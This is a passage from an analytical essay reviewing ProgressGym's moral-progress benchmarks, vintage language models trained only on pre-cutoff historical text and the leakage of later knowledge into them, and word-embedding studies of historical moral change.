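**PG-Coevolve** adds the AI's influence on people and is the closest the project comes to simulating value lock-in. After the AI learns from human answers, the program trains the simulated humans on answers from the next real century, which represent ordinary moral change, and then on the AI's answers. PKU-Alignment's code keeps the actual and simulated histories separate, so the actual one can move forward without altering the simulated one. The score applies the PG-Predict formula to the simulated humans. An AI that repeats an old century's values should hold the simulated humans back and lose points.

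The text describes this as two-way influence, but in the pseudocode the AI always learns from the unaltered historical proxy and never from the humans it has influenced. If the experiments ran that way, they left out half of the feedback loop.

### Following values or extrapolating them

The researchers tested two families of methods, each with two kinds of training, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO adjusts the model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a second network to predict what people prefer.

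"Lifelong" methods train the AI in each century on that century's preferences. The iterative version continues from the previous century's model, while the independent version goes back to the starting model every time. Both versions amount to forecasting that preferences won't change (the "nothing changes" rule).

"Extrapolative" methods predict what people will prefer some centuries ahead and train the AI on the prediction. For each question, the program records which of two answers the human proxy prefers as +1 or −1, then extrapolates the sequence into the future. *K* sets how many centuries ahead to predict, and *M* sets the order of the extrapolation. Qiu and colleagues tested *K* = *M* = 1 and *K* = *M* = 2.

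What "order" means here is unclear, because the paper defines it in two incompatible ways. The printed condition is that the *M*-th difference between successive values is zero. For *M* = 1 that gives

next value − latest value = 0

so the prediction just repeats the latest answer, and "first-order extrapolation" is the lifelong method under another name. For *M* = 2 the condition gives a straight line through the last two centuries. But a theorem in the same appendix describes a curve of degree *M* through the last *M* + 1 centuries, which is a straight line for *M* = 1 and a parabola for *M* = 2. The proof connects the two by treating a degree-*M* curve as one whose *M*-th differences are zero, when it is the differences of order *M* + 1 that must be.

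The researchers probably intended the theorem, because a footnote in the published version equates the lifelong method with order 0, which fits the theorem but makes no sense under the printed condition. The footnote doesn't establish which rule the experiments used, though, and the choice of rule has large effects. In the next table, the sign of a prediction shows which answer the AI trains on, and its size shows how many copies of that example go into the training data, up to five.

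| Preferences in the last three centuries | Straight line, two centuries ahead | Parabola, two centuries ahead |
|---|---|---|
| −1, −1, +1 | +5 | +11, cut to 5 copies |
| −1, +1, +1 | +1 | −5 |

In the second row, people changed their minds between the first century and the second, and kept the new view in the third. The straight line predicts that they will keep it, but the parabola predicts a reversal, so the AI trains on five copies of the abandoned view. If the proxies accepted a practice in the eighteenth century and rejected it in the nineteenth and twentieth, this method would prepare the AI for the practice to return in the twenty-second.

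Recording each preference as +1 or −1 also hides gradual change. If a proxy's support for one answer falls from 95% to 55% over three centuries, the three recorded values are identical, so the program predicts no change. It detects a trend only after support drops below 50%, which is late for a method meant to anticipate moral change.

### The results

Limited computing resources restricted the experiments to the 8B models. Higher scores are better.

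| Method | PG-Follow, RLHF | PG-Follow, DPO | PG-Predict, RLHF | PG-Predict, DPO | PG-Coevolve, RLHF | PG-Coevolve, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifelong, iterative | 3.579 | **7.034** | 23.251 | **31.683** | not run | not run |
| Lifelong, independent | 4.275 | 6.913 | 16.841 | 31.336 | **38.645** | 36.650 |
| First-order extrapolation, iterative | 0.584 | 6.947 | 5.088 | 31.328 | not run | not run |
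| First-order extrapolation, independent | 6.238 | 6.784 | 27.156 | 30.997 | failed | 36.538 |
| Second-order extrapolation, iterative | 2.550 | 6.678 | 18.071 | 30.073 | not run | not run |
| Second-order extrapolation, independent | **6.753** | 6.624 | **29.489** | 29.807 | failed | **38.959** |

The best score on PG-Predict, 31.683, came from a lifelong method that does not extrapolate. With the same DPO training, second-order extrapolation scored 30.073. The DPO scores fall as the order of extrapolation rises, in both the iterative and the independent versions. So where training worked reliably, extrapolation made the AI resemble later centuries slightly less.

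This result is awkward for the project's reasoning. In the unfunded grant proposal *Moral Progress in AI to Prevent Premature Value Lock-in*, Qiu warns that even repeated RLHF could lock in present values. If simply following present values scores best on PG-Predict, the task doesn't reward what Qiu asks for.

With RLHF the order is different. The independent version of second-order extrapolation scored 29.489, well ahead of the better lifelong method's 23.251, but still below all six DPO scores. The RLHF scores also reflect more than values, because repeated training sometimes destroyed a model's ability to follow instructions, and the program then gave it zero for the round. A total of 0.584 out of 8 on PG-Follow almost certainly means that the model had stopped giving usable answers in most centuries. Qiu and colleagues attribute second-order extrapolation's lead on PG-Follow to its stability,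 which would also explain its lead on PG-Predict, but they don't establish why it is more stable.

The DPO columns suggest that PG-Predict hardly measures foresight. In all six cases, a method's PG-Predict score is between 4.50 and 4.57 times its PG-Follow score, so how well it matched the present predicts, within about 2%, how well it resembled the future. That could happen if the nine proxies have such similar values that matching one means matching the rest.

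PG-Coevolve offers the best evidence for extrapolation. With DPO, the second-order method scored 38.959 and the lifelong method 36.650, so the simulated humans came closer to later centuries when the AI extrapolated. But the lifelong method scored 38.645 with RLHF, so changing the training algorithm helped almost as much as adding a forecast. The table gives one score for each combination and no margin of error, and repeating the experiment might change the order of these three.

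Qiu and colleagues noticed that first-order extrapolation was not the best method in any column, and suggested that this hints at "the underlying sophistication of moral progress". That reads too much into the result. If moral change were complicated in a way that a parabola captures and a line doesn't, second-order extrapolation should have done best on PG-Predict with DPO, where it came last. The published version adds three hypotheses for others to test. One is that DPO is the better building block, since it beat RLHF in 13 of 15 direct comparisons. In two of those wins, RLHF broke the model.

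Two controls would have made the table easier to interpret. One is ordinary Llama 3 with no historical training, which might do well on PG-Predict because its values are modern and the score favours late centuries. The other is an AI that keeps its starting values throughout. If that AI also scored around 30, the differences between the methods would mean very little.

### How well the proxies represent the past

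Everything above depends on the human proxies, and the researchers' own check of them was not encouraging. They measured the similarity between every pair of centuries. Worldviews mostly became less similar as the centuries got further apart, as they should if values change gradually. But all nine centuries looked much alike on the moral foundations (harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity).

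Qiu and colleagues suggest that some basic parts of morality have been stable throughout history. This is possible, since people in most periods have disapproved of cheating and valued loyalty. But nine lightly retrained copies of one modern model would produce the same pattern even if past morals had been very different, and a similarity measure that gives high scores too easily would strengthen it. Models trained from scratch on period text could help distinguish the two explanations, because their answers should vary more if the pattern comes from the shared Llama 3 origin.

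The researchers later trained a second set of proxies, hoping to capture historical values better. The published paper analyzes the new set but still lists the proxies' "limited ability" to reflect historical trends in values as a limitation. This limitation matters more than how the algorithms rank, because a perfect score on PG-Predict would mean that an AI had predicted the answers of a retrained Llama 3, and there is little independent evidence that those answers match what people believed in, say, 1650.

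### Value neutrality and new moral ideas

Qiu and colleagues describe their approach as "strictly value-neutral", with no prior assumption about the direction of moral progress. This is true in one sense, because nobody specified in the formula that liberty is better than obedience. If the twenty-first-century proxy had favoured obedience, the formula would have rewarded obedience.

In another sense, the formula makes a strong assumption about value, because PG-Predict and PG-Coevolve give extra weight to later centuries and the paper calls the resulting number a "measure of progress". By this measure, a society that gave up torture in one century and took it up again in the next would have progressed both times. Even if values changed at random, the AI would still get the most credit for resembling those of the last century. The questionnaire's wording is not quite neutral either, since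 the paper's definition of how to count answers refers to the "progressively-inclined" option.

The researchers could, without contradicting themselves, defend the score as only a test of prediction and leave the moral judgment to whoever uses it. But they would then have to give up the name "progress" and would lose much of the reason for training an AI on the result.

Extrapolation can also only strengthen or weaken existing attitudes. The questions and their two possible answers stay fixed for nine centuries, so an AI can predict that people will care more about harm, but it can't introduce an idea that no question mentions. Qiu and colleagues regard new concepts as a main driver of past moral progress and call their absence a foundational challenge for methods that learn from historical data. They suggest using AI systems to reason about moral philosophy as an alternative or a supplement.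 The tasks and algorithms they tested include no such reasoning; the AI has to pick answers in the right proportions but never has to argue for a view.

### Later work

The researchers meant ProgressGym to be a starting point, and released its data, models and code, with a leaderboard for other people's algorithms. Early signs of use were modest. In May 2025, Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, recorded that 22 users had bookmarked the code and that there were three copies for further development. The code had last changed on 30 March. These figures exclude anyone who downloaded only the models or historical texts. PKU-Alignment's *Quickstart* includes an option to run the benchmark with 70B models, which would show whether larger proxies reflect their centuries any better.

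*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up, examines the danger that motivated ProgressGym. Its hypothesis is that the feedback loop between models and their users narrows the range of human ideas and may make false beliefs permanent. The paper formalizes this hypothesis and tests it partly in simulations with language models as the agents. This work bears on whether lock-in is a real threat, and so on how much a remedy is needed, but it doesn't fix the historical proxies or supply a better measure of moral foresight.

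## Can a model be kept from knowing how history turned out?

ProgressGym's historical models were built from Llama 3, which had already been trained on text about how the slave trade ended. This is temporal leakage, in which information from after the cutoff reaches a model through its data or its training. Leakage produces lookahead bias, where a model appears to predict events that it has actually memorized. To avoid this, researchers have tried prompting a modern model to respond as if it had no later knowledge, retraining a modern model on old text, and training a new model only on old text. Only the new model starts without later information, and keeping that information out has proved hard.

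### Prompting and retraining modern models

*Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens, 2025) compared all three approaches by having models continue passages from books first published between 1905 and 1914. GPT-4o, a large commercial model, received the book's date, a long excerpt and an instruction to continue in the same style. The new model, GPT-1914, had 774 million parameters and was trained only on books from 1880 to 1914, about 26.5 billion tokens. Training took 90 hours on eight processors, and the computing cost about $1,440.

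The researchers graded the results with another model that guesses when a passage was written. They compared its guesses for each model's text with its guesses for genuine passages, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two distributions are identical. GPT-1914 scored 0.006 and GPT-4o scored 0.310. Giving GPT-4o twenty examples instead of one slightly worsened its score, to 0.350, and the guesses for its text still peaked in the twenty-first century.

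The researchers then trained GPT-4o-mini, a smaller commercial model, on about 2,000 passages from the period. Its text scored 0.002, better than GPT-1914's, even though GPT-4o-mini had learned from modern text first. The measure detects style, and a model can write convincing Edwardian prose while retaining information from later years, such as who won the First World War.

Human readers were harder to fool. The test used 250 passages on subjects that people understood differently at the time, such as beriberi, which writers often blamed on a fungus instead of a poor diet. Experts saw four unlabelled answers to the same question and had to pick the one from a period source. They picked the genuine passage 56% of the time, the answer from a retrained GPT-4o-mini 30%, GPT-4o's 10% and the ordinary GPT-4o-mini's 4%. GPT-1914 was not among the choices, so the experiment doesn't show whether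 it would have done better.

In an earlier version of the experiment, experts judged one answer at a time and found this difficult. Two experts agreed about 79% of the time, and they often had to do research before deciding. Underwood and colleagues give an example of these judgment calls: "How ethnocentric is ethnocentric enough to be plausible for 1914?" An examiner who relies on readers to notice modern moral attitudes in a model's answers will have the same trouble.

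Göttlich, Loibner and Voth argue in *History LLMs* that no prompt can fully remove hindsight, because a model can't forget what it has learned, just as a historian of the 1938 Munich Agreement can't forget the war that followed. At a workshop they organised in Zurich, another group presented a system that gives a modern model a historical identity and then checks its answers for anachronisms. That group now plans to train its own model on old text.

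Retraining may be enough to produce dialogue in period style, but a backtest needs a model that lacks a specific piece of knowledge.

### Models trained only on old text

Göttlich and colleagues built Ranke-4B, a family of 4-billion-parameter models trained on 80 billion tokens of text, with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. They left out documents of doubtful date and, when a document had several possible dates, used the latest. They pretrained and fine-tuned each model on text from before its cutoff. Having several cutoffs is useful for moral questions because an examiner can put the same question to models that differ mainly in how much history their training text covers.

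The largest vintage model described so far is talkie, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford released in April 2026 (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). It has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court decisions. Its training text stops at the end of 1930 because works up to that date are out of copyright in the United States. Llama 3 was trained on nearly 60 times as much text.

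TypewriterLM, the model in *A Language Model from 1913*, has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913. Nearly 98% of the text comes from Harvard Library's digitised books. The rest includes Hansard, Royal Society papers and proceedings of the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. Because there was so little text, the researchers made about 2.6 passes over it in training. They also built a new tokenizer, the list of words and word fragments the model reads and writes, because an existing one would have contained modern vocabulary.

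Smaller models are much cheaper to train. In *Pretraining Language Models for Diachronic Linguistic Change Discovery*, Fittschen, Li and colleagues used modest historical collections to train models that are useful for studying changes in word meaning. *Lüshi-1840* (October 2026) describes a Classical Chinese model with 983 million parameters that was trained in 21 hours on one processor, and *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained on Polish text from before 1918.

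Levine and colleagues hoped to release a much larger successor to talkie, comparable to GPT-3, in the summer of 2026. They estimated that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for something like the original ChatGPT. The larger model does not seem to have appeared by the autumn. In September, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) were still testing the 13-billion-parameter talkie in *Chronologic*.

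### How later text gets in

The simplest way for later knowledge to enter the training data is through a misdated document. TypewriterLM has a cutoff of 1913, but when asked when Czechoslovakia was founded, it correctly answered that the country became a republic in 1918. The researchers found a probable source in *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a series that began in 1882. Library catalogues often date a whole series by its first volume, so the date filter had let in volumes published after 1913.

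An early version of TypewriterLM also stated that the Civil Rights Act of 1964 had abolished segregation in the United States. This information probably came from a late volume of the *Journal of the House of Representatives*, which began in 1789. Because the leaked fact is the outcome of a moral dispute, an examiner who asked this model whether segregation would last could have mistaken information leaked through a cataloguing error for foresight.

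Old Chinese books are harder to date because the digital collections don't record publication dates. *Lüshi-1840* first assigned each book to the first dynasty named in its opening lines. This rule placed the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the sixth-century Liang dynasty because his surname is also the dynasty's name. The resulting collection contained modern writing but almost nothing from the two centuries before 1840.

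For the second attempt, a modern language model sorted most of the books by title, category and opening lines. It supplied only labels, so none of its writing entered the training text. Further rules removed suspicious books and paragraphs. A search for signs of modernity that the rules had not checked for still found at least four books that probably date from after 1840.

Later editors also add introductions and footnotes to old books. One medical classic in the *Lüshi-1840* collection contained 2,741 notes by its editor of 1924, and two other books had closing notes from 1914 and 1921. The punctuation is modern too. For a moral test, the worst case would be a modern edition of an abolitionist pamphlet, whose introduction would probably explain how the campaign ended. Levine and colleagues tried to catch such documents with a classifier that looks for anachronistic word sequences, but some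 got through.

Scanned books also carry library stamps, catalogue numbers, donors' names and web addresses. TypewriterLM's data cleaning used rules to remove these. An earlier model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 produced the phrase "Digitized by Google". A model can learn almost nothing about how history turned out from these additions, but they show that a date filter can date a book correctly and still miss text added later.

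Turning page images into text can also introduce errors. Older text-recognition software garbles words, and Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on its output learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions. Simple automatic corrections raised the figure to about 70%. Newer software, which uses a modern language model to read the image, is more accurate but sometimes inserts modern facts that aren't on the page. Levine and colleagues are therefore building their own text-recognition system for historical documents. ProgressGym used a modern model to repair old texts, which carried a similar risk.

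### Post-training without a modern teacher

Post-training normally requires examples written by modern people or modern models, which bring modern facts and manners with them.

Levine and colleagues first made question-and-answer pairs for talkie from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks, letter-writing guides and encyclopedias. They then trained talkie towards the answers that Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of Anthropic's models, judged better. Claude's average rating of how well talkie followed instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. The last round of training used conversations between talkie and another Claude model.

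Levine and colleagues accept that this inevitably makes talkie's behaviour anachronistic. A smaller version wrote in listicles after the process, which is easy to notice. If Claude preferred answers that sound fair-minded to a reader in 2026, the effect would be much harder to see, and it would damage a moral test more because Claude's preferences are probably close to the answer key. Levine and colleagues hope eventually to use vintage models as the judges.

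The TypewriterLM researchers used a stricter rule. They built each training answer from a passage in a pre-1913 document, and a program accepted the answer only if

every word of the answer is in *V*(*p*) ∪ *A*

Here *V*(*p*) is the set of words in the source passage *p*, and *A* is a short list of grammatical words such as "the", "this" and "thou". Any number in the answer must also appear in the passage. The program makes small allowances for scanning errors and for different forms of the same word.

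This rule is stricter than a ban on modern vocabulary. If a passage about the franchise never uses the word "equality", the answer can't use it either, although the word is centuries old. But the rule can't exclude a modern opinion expressed in old words. Every word in "women ought to vote" was available in 1700. Taking the answers from period passages makes such opinions less likely, but this protection comes more from the passages than from the word check.

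Modern models still had some influence. A language model ranked candidates for the first 1,000 answers, Claude Opus wrote the questions for them, and people reviewed the results. The researchers then trained TypewriterLM itself to write questions for a much larger set of answers, and kept the 287,860 pairs that passed a language model's quality filter. Such a filter could favour passages whose attitudes seem reasonable today, even without changing their wording.

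The rule may also make the model less useful. GPT-4o-mini judged TypewriterLM against GPT-1900, a vintage model less than half its size that was trained on freely written modern answers. On 376 suitable prompts, the better version of TypewriterLM won 46.5% of the comparisons. The judge may have been biased toward modern-sounding answers, so this is only weak evidence that the rule reduces usefulness.

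An examiner can avoid this problem by using the model before post-training. Completing the unfinished sentences in *Time Machine Experiments* requires only a model that continues text, as does comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no". This seems the better choice for a moral backtest, though the examiner then can't question the model about its reasons in conversation.

### Testing whether the cutoff worked

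One check measures surprisingness: a model with no information from after its cutoff should assign lower probability to descriptions of later events than to descriptions of earlier ones. Surprisingness is measured per byte instead of per token, so it can be compared across models that split text in different ways. TypewriterLM averages 1.60 bits per byte for later events and 1.24 for earlier ones. At those averages, a 60-byte description of a later event is about three million times less probable than one of the same length for an earlier event.

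The TypewriterLM researchers took these averages from 2,344 events in Wikipedia's timelines for 1700 to 2025. They gave each model a fixed opening question, followed by a description of the event and its year, and scored only the description and year. Surprisingness began to rise around the cutoff for the vintage models and stayed higher afterwards, but it was roughly flat for a modern Llama model. Levine and colleagues found a similar rise, steepest in the 1950s and 1960s, when they tested talkie on nearly 5,000 events from the *New York Times*.

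These curves are good evidence that a model has read much less about later periods, but poor evidence that it has read nothing about them. *Lüshi-1840* tested its model on Chinese court annals compiled after the cutoff, which describe events year by year. The score was how surprising the text was to the model, divided by how surprising it was to a modern model. For a smaller version of the Chinese model, the average score was 1.33 times as high for events after 1840 as for events up to 1820. When the researcher added later court records and books, making the training text only 2.7% larger, this figure fell to 1.16. So the curve responded to a substantial block of later documents, but none of the tests detected the stray notes and prefaces that the audit had found in the training text.

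A rising curve doesn't even show that a model is vintage, because a model that started out modern can produce one. The researcher tested SikuGPT2, a modern Chinese model that was then trained on a large imperial collection whose first set was completed in 1782. Its curve also rose from the 1820s.

The same experiment revealed the opposite problem, that a model's training data may contain little about the last years before its cutoff. *Lüshi-1840*'s curve starts to climb well before 1840 because the court records it was trained on stop in 1820, and officials compiled the next reign's records only in 1856. Newspapers would shorten this delay, but TypewriterLM's corpus consists almost entirely of books. A similar model with an 1850 cutoff might have been trained on very little text about the 1848 women's rights convention at Seneca Falls.

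Direct questions can reveal leaks that an average hides. The TypewriterLM researchers removed events whose descriptions contained a year, kept those that Gemini, a modern Google model, could identify and date, and asked each vintage model about the remaining 1,744. Under the strict standard, a correct answer had to give the year and a true detail that wasn't in the question. The relaxed standard required only the detail.

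| Model after post-training | Earlier events recalled (strict / relaxed) | Later events recalled (strict / relaxed) |
|---|---|---|
| talkie | 34.5% / 53.3% | 0.0% / 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM, larger question set | 6.2% / 20.3% | 0.1% / 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 5.6% / 13.5% | 0.0% / 0.2% |

The low figures for later events partly reflect TypewriterLM's poor recall. It could recall only 6.2% of the events it was supposed to know about, so it would miss most leaked events too. If it recalls leaked events as often as legitimate ones, the relaxed figures (0.6% for later events and 20.3% for earlier ones) would suggest that its training text covers about 3% of the later events, or some 35 of the 1,168 in the test. The true figure could be lower if some correct details were lucky guesses, or higher because a model is less likely to remember something it has read only once.

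Such a test can miss a leak. For example, when asked who was president in 1936 and what laws he signed, talkie named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed three New Deal measures. An informed reader in 1930 might have guessed the name, since Roosevelt was governor of New York, but not the laws. The model dated two of them to 1935 instead of 1933, which suggests that it had picked up fragments of later information.

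Levine and colleagues attribute this answer to an earlier 7-billion-parameter version in their text, but to the 13-billion-parameter version in their caption. They report that the larger model has learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. But talkie gave no strictly correct answers about later events in the test's final run. In a previous run, it had described the New Deal and dated it to 1933.

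Another approach estimates leakage from a drop in scores at the cutoff. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) applies it to programming problems with known release dates. A model that has seen the older solutions should do worse on problems released after its cutoff, but newer problems may also be harder. So the method subtracts the drop for control models whose cutoffs come later than all the problems. What remains is the estimated leakage:

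leakage = (model's drop in score) − (control models' drop in score)

This approach uses 713 to 1,055 problems per model. A moral version would have too few past reforms to draw on, although the later models in the Ranke-4B family could serve as controls for the earlier ones.

None of these checks is designed to find leaked values. An essay from the 1960s left in the training data by mistake could make a model more sympathetic to racial equality without teaching it any dates. The TypewriterLM researchers acknowledge that their model may have absorbed social attitudes from after 1913, and that someone would have to elicit and judge specific answers to detect them.

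### Cleanliness against ability

Keeping knowledge of later history out of a model is of little use if the model can't follow an argument. *A Language Model from 1913* compares models, before any post-training, on two sets of school science questions and on HellaSwag, in which the model chooses the most sensible continuation of an everyday description. Guessing would score about 25% on each.

| Model | Cutoff | Parameters | Easier science | Harder science | HellaSwag |
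|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.22 billion | 30.3% | 22.0% | 25.9% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.29 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% | 32.3% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% | 49.8% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.55 billion | 50.8% | 28.2% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% | 65.9% |

TypewriterLM scored 27.9% on the harder science questions, which is barely better than guessing, so the paper's description of this as "nontrivial reasoning capability" is generous. The strongest vintage model, talkie, does about as well on HellaSwag as GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model that OpenAI released in 2019. Both are far behind Qwen3-4B, which is tiny compared with today's leading systems.

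Part of this gap comes from the wording of the tests. The researchers rewrote 2,048 HellaSwag questions about timeless activities, such as cooking and fishing, in the prose of around 1800. TypewriterLM's accuracy rose from 36.2% to 40.0%, while Qwen3-4B's fell from 66.2% to 54.0%. The difference between them shrank from 30 percentage points to 14.

For a fairer comparison, Levine and colleagues trained a "modern twin" of talkie, using the same design and amount of computation but text from the web. The twin did better on average. Removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap, and the two models were similar on basic language understanding and arithmetic. The researchers suspect that bad transcriptions and the mix of subjects in old books explain much of the remaining gap.

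A date filter by itself seems to reduce a model's performance only slightly when there is enough text. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* describes models of up to 4 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens of web text, with monthly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. They performed nearly as well as leading open models of similar size, though some gaps remained. These models could help researchers study recent changes of opinion. Studying abolition or women's suffrage would require much earlier cutoffs, which leave less text, and researchers can't get more by waiting.

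The *Chronologic* benchmark tests what a vintage model is good for despite its weakness. It contains 866 questions based on 187 English texts from 1831 to 1930, and each question specifies a point of view, such as that of an Indian nationalist historian in 1922. In one form of the test, a model is correct if it gives the genuine answer a higher probability than several wrong or anachronistic ones. On questions that call for a short passage in a given voice, talkie was correct 24.9% of the time, its modern twin 13.6%, and Qwen 2.5, a modern model with 72 billion parameters, 8.8%.

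When models had to write their own answers, however, Underwood and colleagues found that those trained only on historical text could not compete with commercial ones. This suggests using current vintage models for tasks that an examiner can score from the probabilities they assign, such as forecasting a reform or choosing between two speeches. They are much less suited to writing a new argument for women's suffrage.

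For a moral backtest, keeping later history out of the training data should probably take priority over capability. If a weak model trained this way fails to anticipate abolition, the examiner learns little, because a more capable one might have succeeded. Success would be interesting, though, because the model couldn't have learned the outcome from its training data. When a powerful model that may have been trained on text about abolition gives the right answer, the examiner can't tell whether it anticipated abolition or recalled it.

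### What no date filter removes

Even if every document had the right date and no page carried a later note, the collection would still reflect decisions people made after the cutoff about what to keep, reprint and scan. A campaign that won is more likely to have admirers who preserve its early pamphlets.

Some invented numbers show how large the effect could be. Suppose 2 of every 100 pamphlets on votes for women published before 1850 were in favour. If libraries later kept 60% of those and 10% of the rest, the favourable ones would make up about 11% of the survivors. They would then be more than five times as common in a model's training text as they were among the pamphlets originally published, which could raise the model's estimate of the chance that women would get the vote. Restricting the training text to books a library had catalogued by 1850 would reduce this bias, though it wouldn't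 recover books the library later threw away.

Technical choices further skew which texts are included. The TypewriterLM researchers kept a Harvard book only if its text-recognition score was above 92, which probably excluded a larger share of cheap and badly printed works. *Lüshi-1840* leaves out 825 books that the researcher couldn't date and so underrepresents poorly documented kinds of writing. Göttlich and colleagues cite Ahmad's argument that unequal survival, digitisation and language coverage can make historical models reproduce colonial hierarchies.

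*Kirekesztő, rasszista és szexista lett a levéltári anyagokon betanított mesterséges intelligencia* (2026), an article in the Hungarian history magazine Múlt-kor, reports that the researchers Jacob Polay, Chloë Farr and Jessica Jack found serious methodological and historical distortions in talkie. The article's title calls the model exclusionary, racist and sexist. An accurate model of 1930 should reproduce some prejudice, but it is harder to tell whether talkie reflects the opinions of people in 1930 or only of those whose writing reached a library.

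Many of the people most affected by a moral change left few texts. TypewriterLM's corpus includes records of ordinary people speaking in court at the Old Bailey, but these records make up 0.07% of it, and the witnesses were answering a court's questions. Hansard records what members of Parliament said about women's votes, but no woman sat in the Commons until 1919. In much of the American South before the Civil War, it was illegal to teach enslaved people to read or write. Some who escaped published their life stories, often with the help of white abolitionists, but slaveholders and their allies could put their views on record in newspapers, sermons, courts and legislatures.

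For *Chronologic*, Underwood and colleagues looked for books by women, the autobiography of a formerly enslaved man, and English books published in cities such as Bombay, Dublin and Tokyo. That is feasible for a benchmark of 187 texts, but a training corpus needs billions of words. Developers can give extra weight to the testimony that survives, but they can't supply what nobody was able to write down.

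## What have models learned about moral change from old texts?

Researchers have measured moral change in old texts far more often than they have tested whether a model could anticipate it. To measure how attitudes to slavery changed between 1800 and 1900, a researcher can compare texts from both ends of the century. To test whether a model could have anticipated that change, the researcher must limit it to texts written by 1800 and check its predictions against later ones. A good measurement could supply delayed labels for periods without opinion polls, but it wouldn't show that anyone could have predicted the change.

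### Moral sentiment in word meanings

Many of these measurements use word embeddings, which represent each word's meaning as a long list of numbers, called a vector. A program learns the vectors by predicting words from the words around them, so words that appear in similar contexts, such as "fork" and "knife", get vectors that point in similar directions. If researchers train a separate set of embeddings on each decade's books and align the sets, they can track how a word's vector changes over time.

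Xie, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues (2020), in *Text-based inference of moral sentiment change*, traced how the moral associations of words changed over the two centuries from 1800. They averaged the word embeddings for lists of virtues, vices and morally neutral things, then checked which average a given word was closest to. "Slavery" began near the border between virtue and vice and gradually moved towards vice. "Democracy" moved from the side of vice, where it was associated with subversion, to the side of virtue, where it was associated with fairness.

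"Gay" stayed in the neutral region for most of the period. But the word only came to mean homosexual in the twentieth century, so its neutral position in 1850 doesn't show what people then thought of homosexuality. The starting position of "slavery" is also easy to misread, because an embedding averages over every use of a word. Abolitionists who condemned slavery and planters who defended it could together put the word in the middle, even if hardly any writer was undecided.

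Leach, Kitchin and Sutton (2023), in *Word embeddings reveal growing moral concern for people, animals and the environment*, asked a broader question. They chose 84 words in six groups: family, ingroup (such as "ally"), outgroup ("enemy"), marginalized people ("beggar", "Jew", "woman"), animals and the environment. For each decade from the 1830s to the 1990s, they used embeddings from Google Books to calculate

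concern score = average similarity to words of concern − average similarity to words of indifference

The similarity is the cosine, which ProgressGym also uses. Words of concern include "compassion" and "help", and words of indifference include "apathy" and "neglect".

The scores rose over time, with a standardized slope of 0.12 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.18). If the slope was standardized in the usual way, the total rise over 160 years was roughly 0.4 standard deviations. The average gap between family and outgroup words over the whole period was almost 2 standard deviations. The trend is therefore statistically clear but small, as Leach and colleagues acknowledge. This finding is closer than one might expect to that of Qiu and colleagues, whose models of nine centuries barely differed on basic moral foundations.

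Concern for marginalized people grew faster than concern for family and ingroup, which fits the idea of an expanding moral circle. But the words with the lowest scores did not generally rise faster than those with the highest. The researchers still found the upward trend after controlling for how positive the language was and how often each word appeared, and they also found it in fiction and in a separate collection of American texts.

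One weakness is that the concern list includes "concerning", which in older prose usually means "about". A change in how authors used that word could alter the scores without any change in sympathy. The method also misses concern that authors express without such words. For example, *Uncle Tom's Cabin* turned readers against slavery largely by describing it.

Leach and colleagues report that concern for something in one decade predicted more positive language about it in the next, while positive language did not predict later concern. This looks like anticipation, but it doesn't test foresight because they estimated the relationship from the whole period at once. They would have had to estimate it from, say, the decades before 1900 and then predict the rest.

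### Reconstructing what people associated with a word

Words can appear together in texts without being linked in people's minds. For example, "cigarettes" may often occur near "law" before anyone considers smoking immoral. *Historical reconstruction of human moralization with word association and text corpora* (Ramezani, Stellar and colleagues) therefore starts from experiments in which people say what a word brings to mind. For "smoking", common replies include "unhealthy", "addiction" and "bad". The share of replies that are moral terms gives the word's moral relevance, and the balance of positive and negative ones gives its moral polarity.

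Nobody ran such experiments in 1850, so the researchers trained a neural network to estimate the answers. The network used counts of how often words occurred together in a period's texts, along with vectors from BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They applied it to about 400 million words of American text from the 1850s to the 2000s, and to 1.8 million *New York Times* articles from 1987 to 2007. This produced a moral history of more than 20,000 concepts. For example, diseases became more morally relevant over time, while supernatural beings became less so.

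The estimates from the American texts correlated at about 0.67 with people's real associations, for both relevance and polarity, which accounts for a little under half of the variation between words. For the average relevance of whole categories, such as diseases, the correlation was 0.74, compared with 0.57 when the researchers used GPT-4o instead. This accuracy is good for such a difficult task, but the real associations date from 2011 to 2018, so these figures are weak evidence of how accurate the estimates are for the 1850s.

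For earlier periods, the researchers checked whether the estimates followed known events. The moral relevance of "Axis" jumped in the 1940s and peaked again in the 2000s, after George W. Bush spoke of an "axis of evil". Countries and groups had slightly higher relevance and slightly more negative polarity in wartime than in peacetime. These checks suggest that the method can detect large shifts, but they can't confirm how strongly an ordinary reader in 1850 associated a particular practice with wrongdoing. A network trained on modern associations may also attribute some of them to earlier periods.

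In another result, the losing side in a war tended to have a more negative polarity than the winning side. The American collection is divided by decade, so its texts from the 1940s include some from after the Axis powers had lost. If the same thing happens with moral disputes, part of what looks like a change in moral judgment may reflect which side won, which would make such measurements less reliable as labels.

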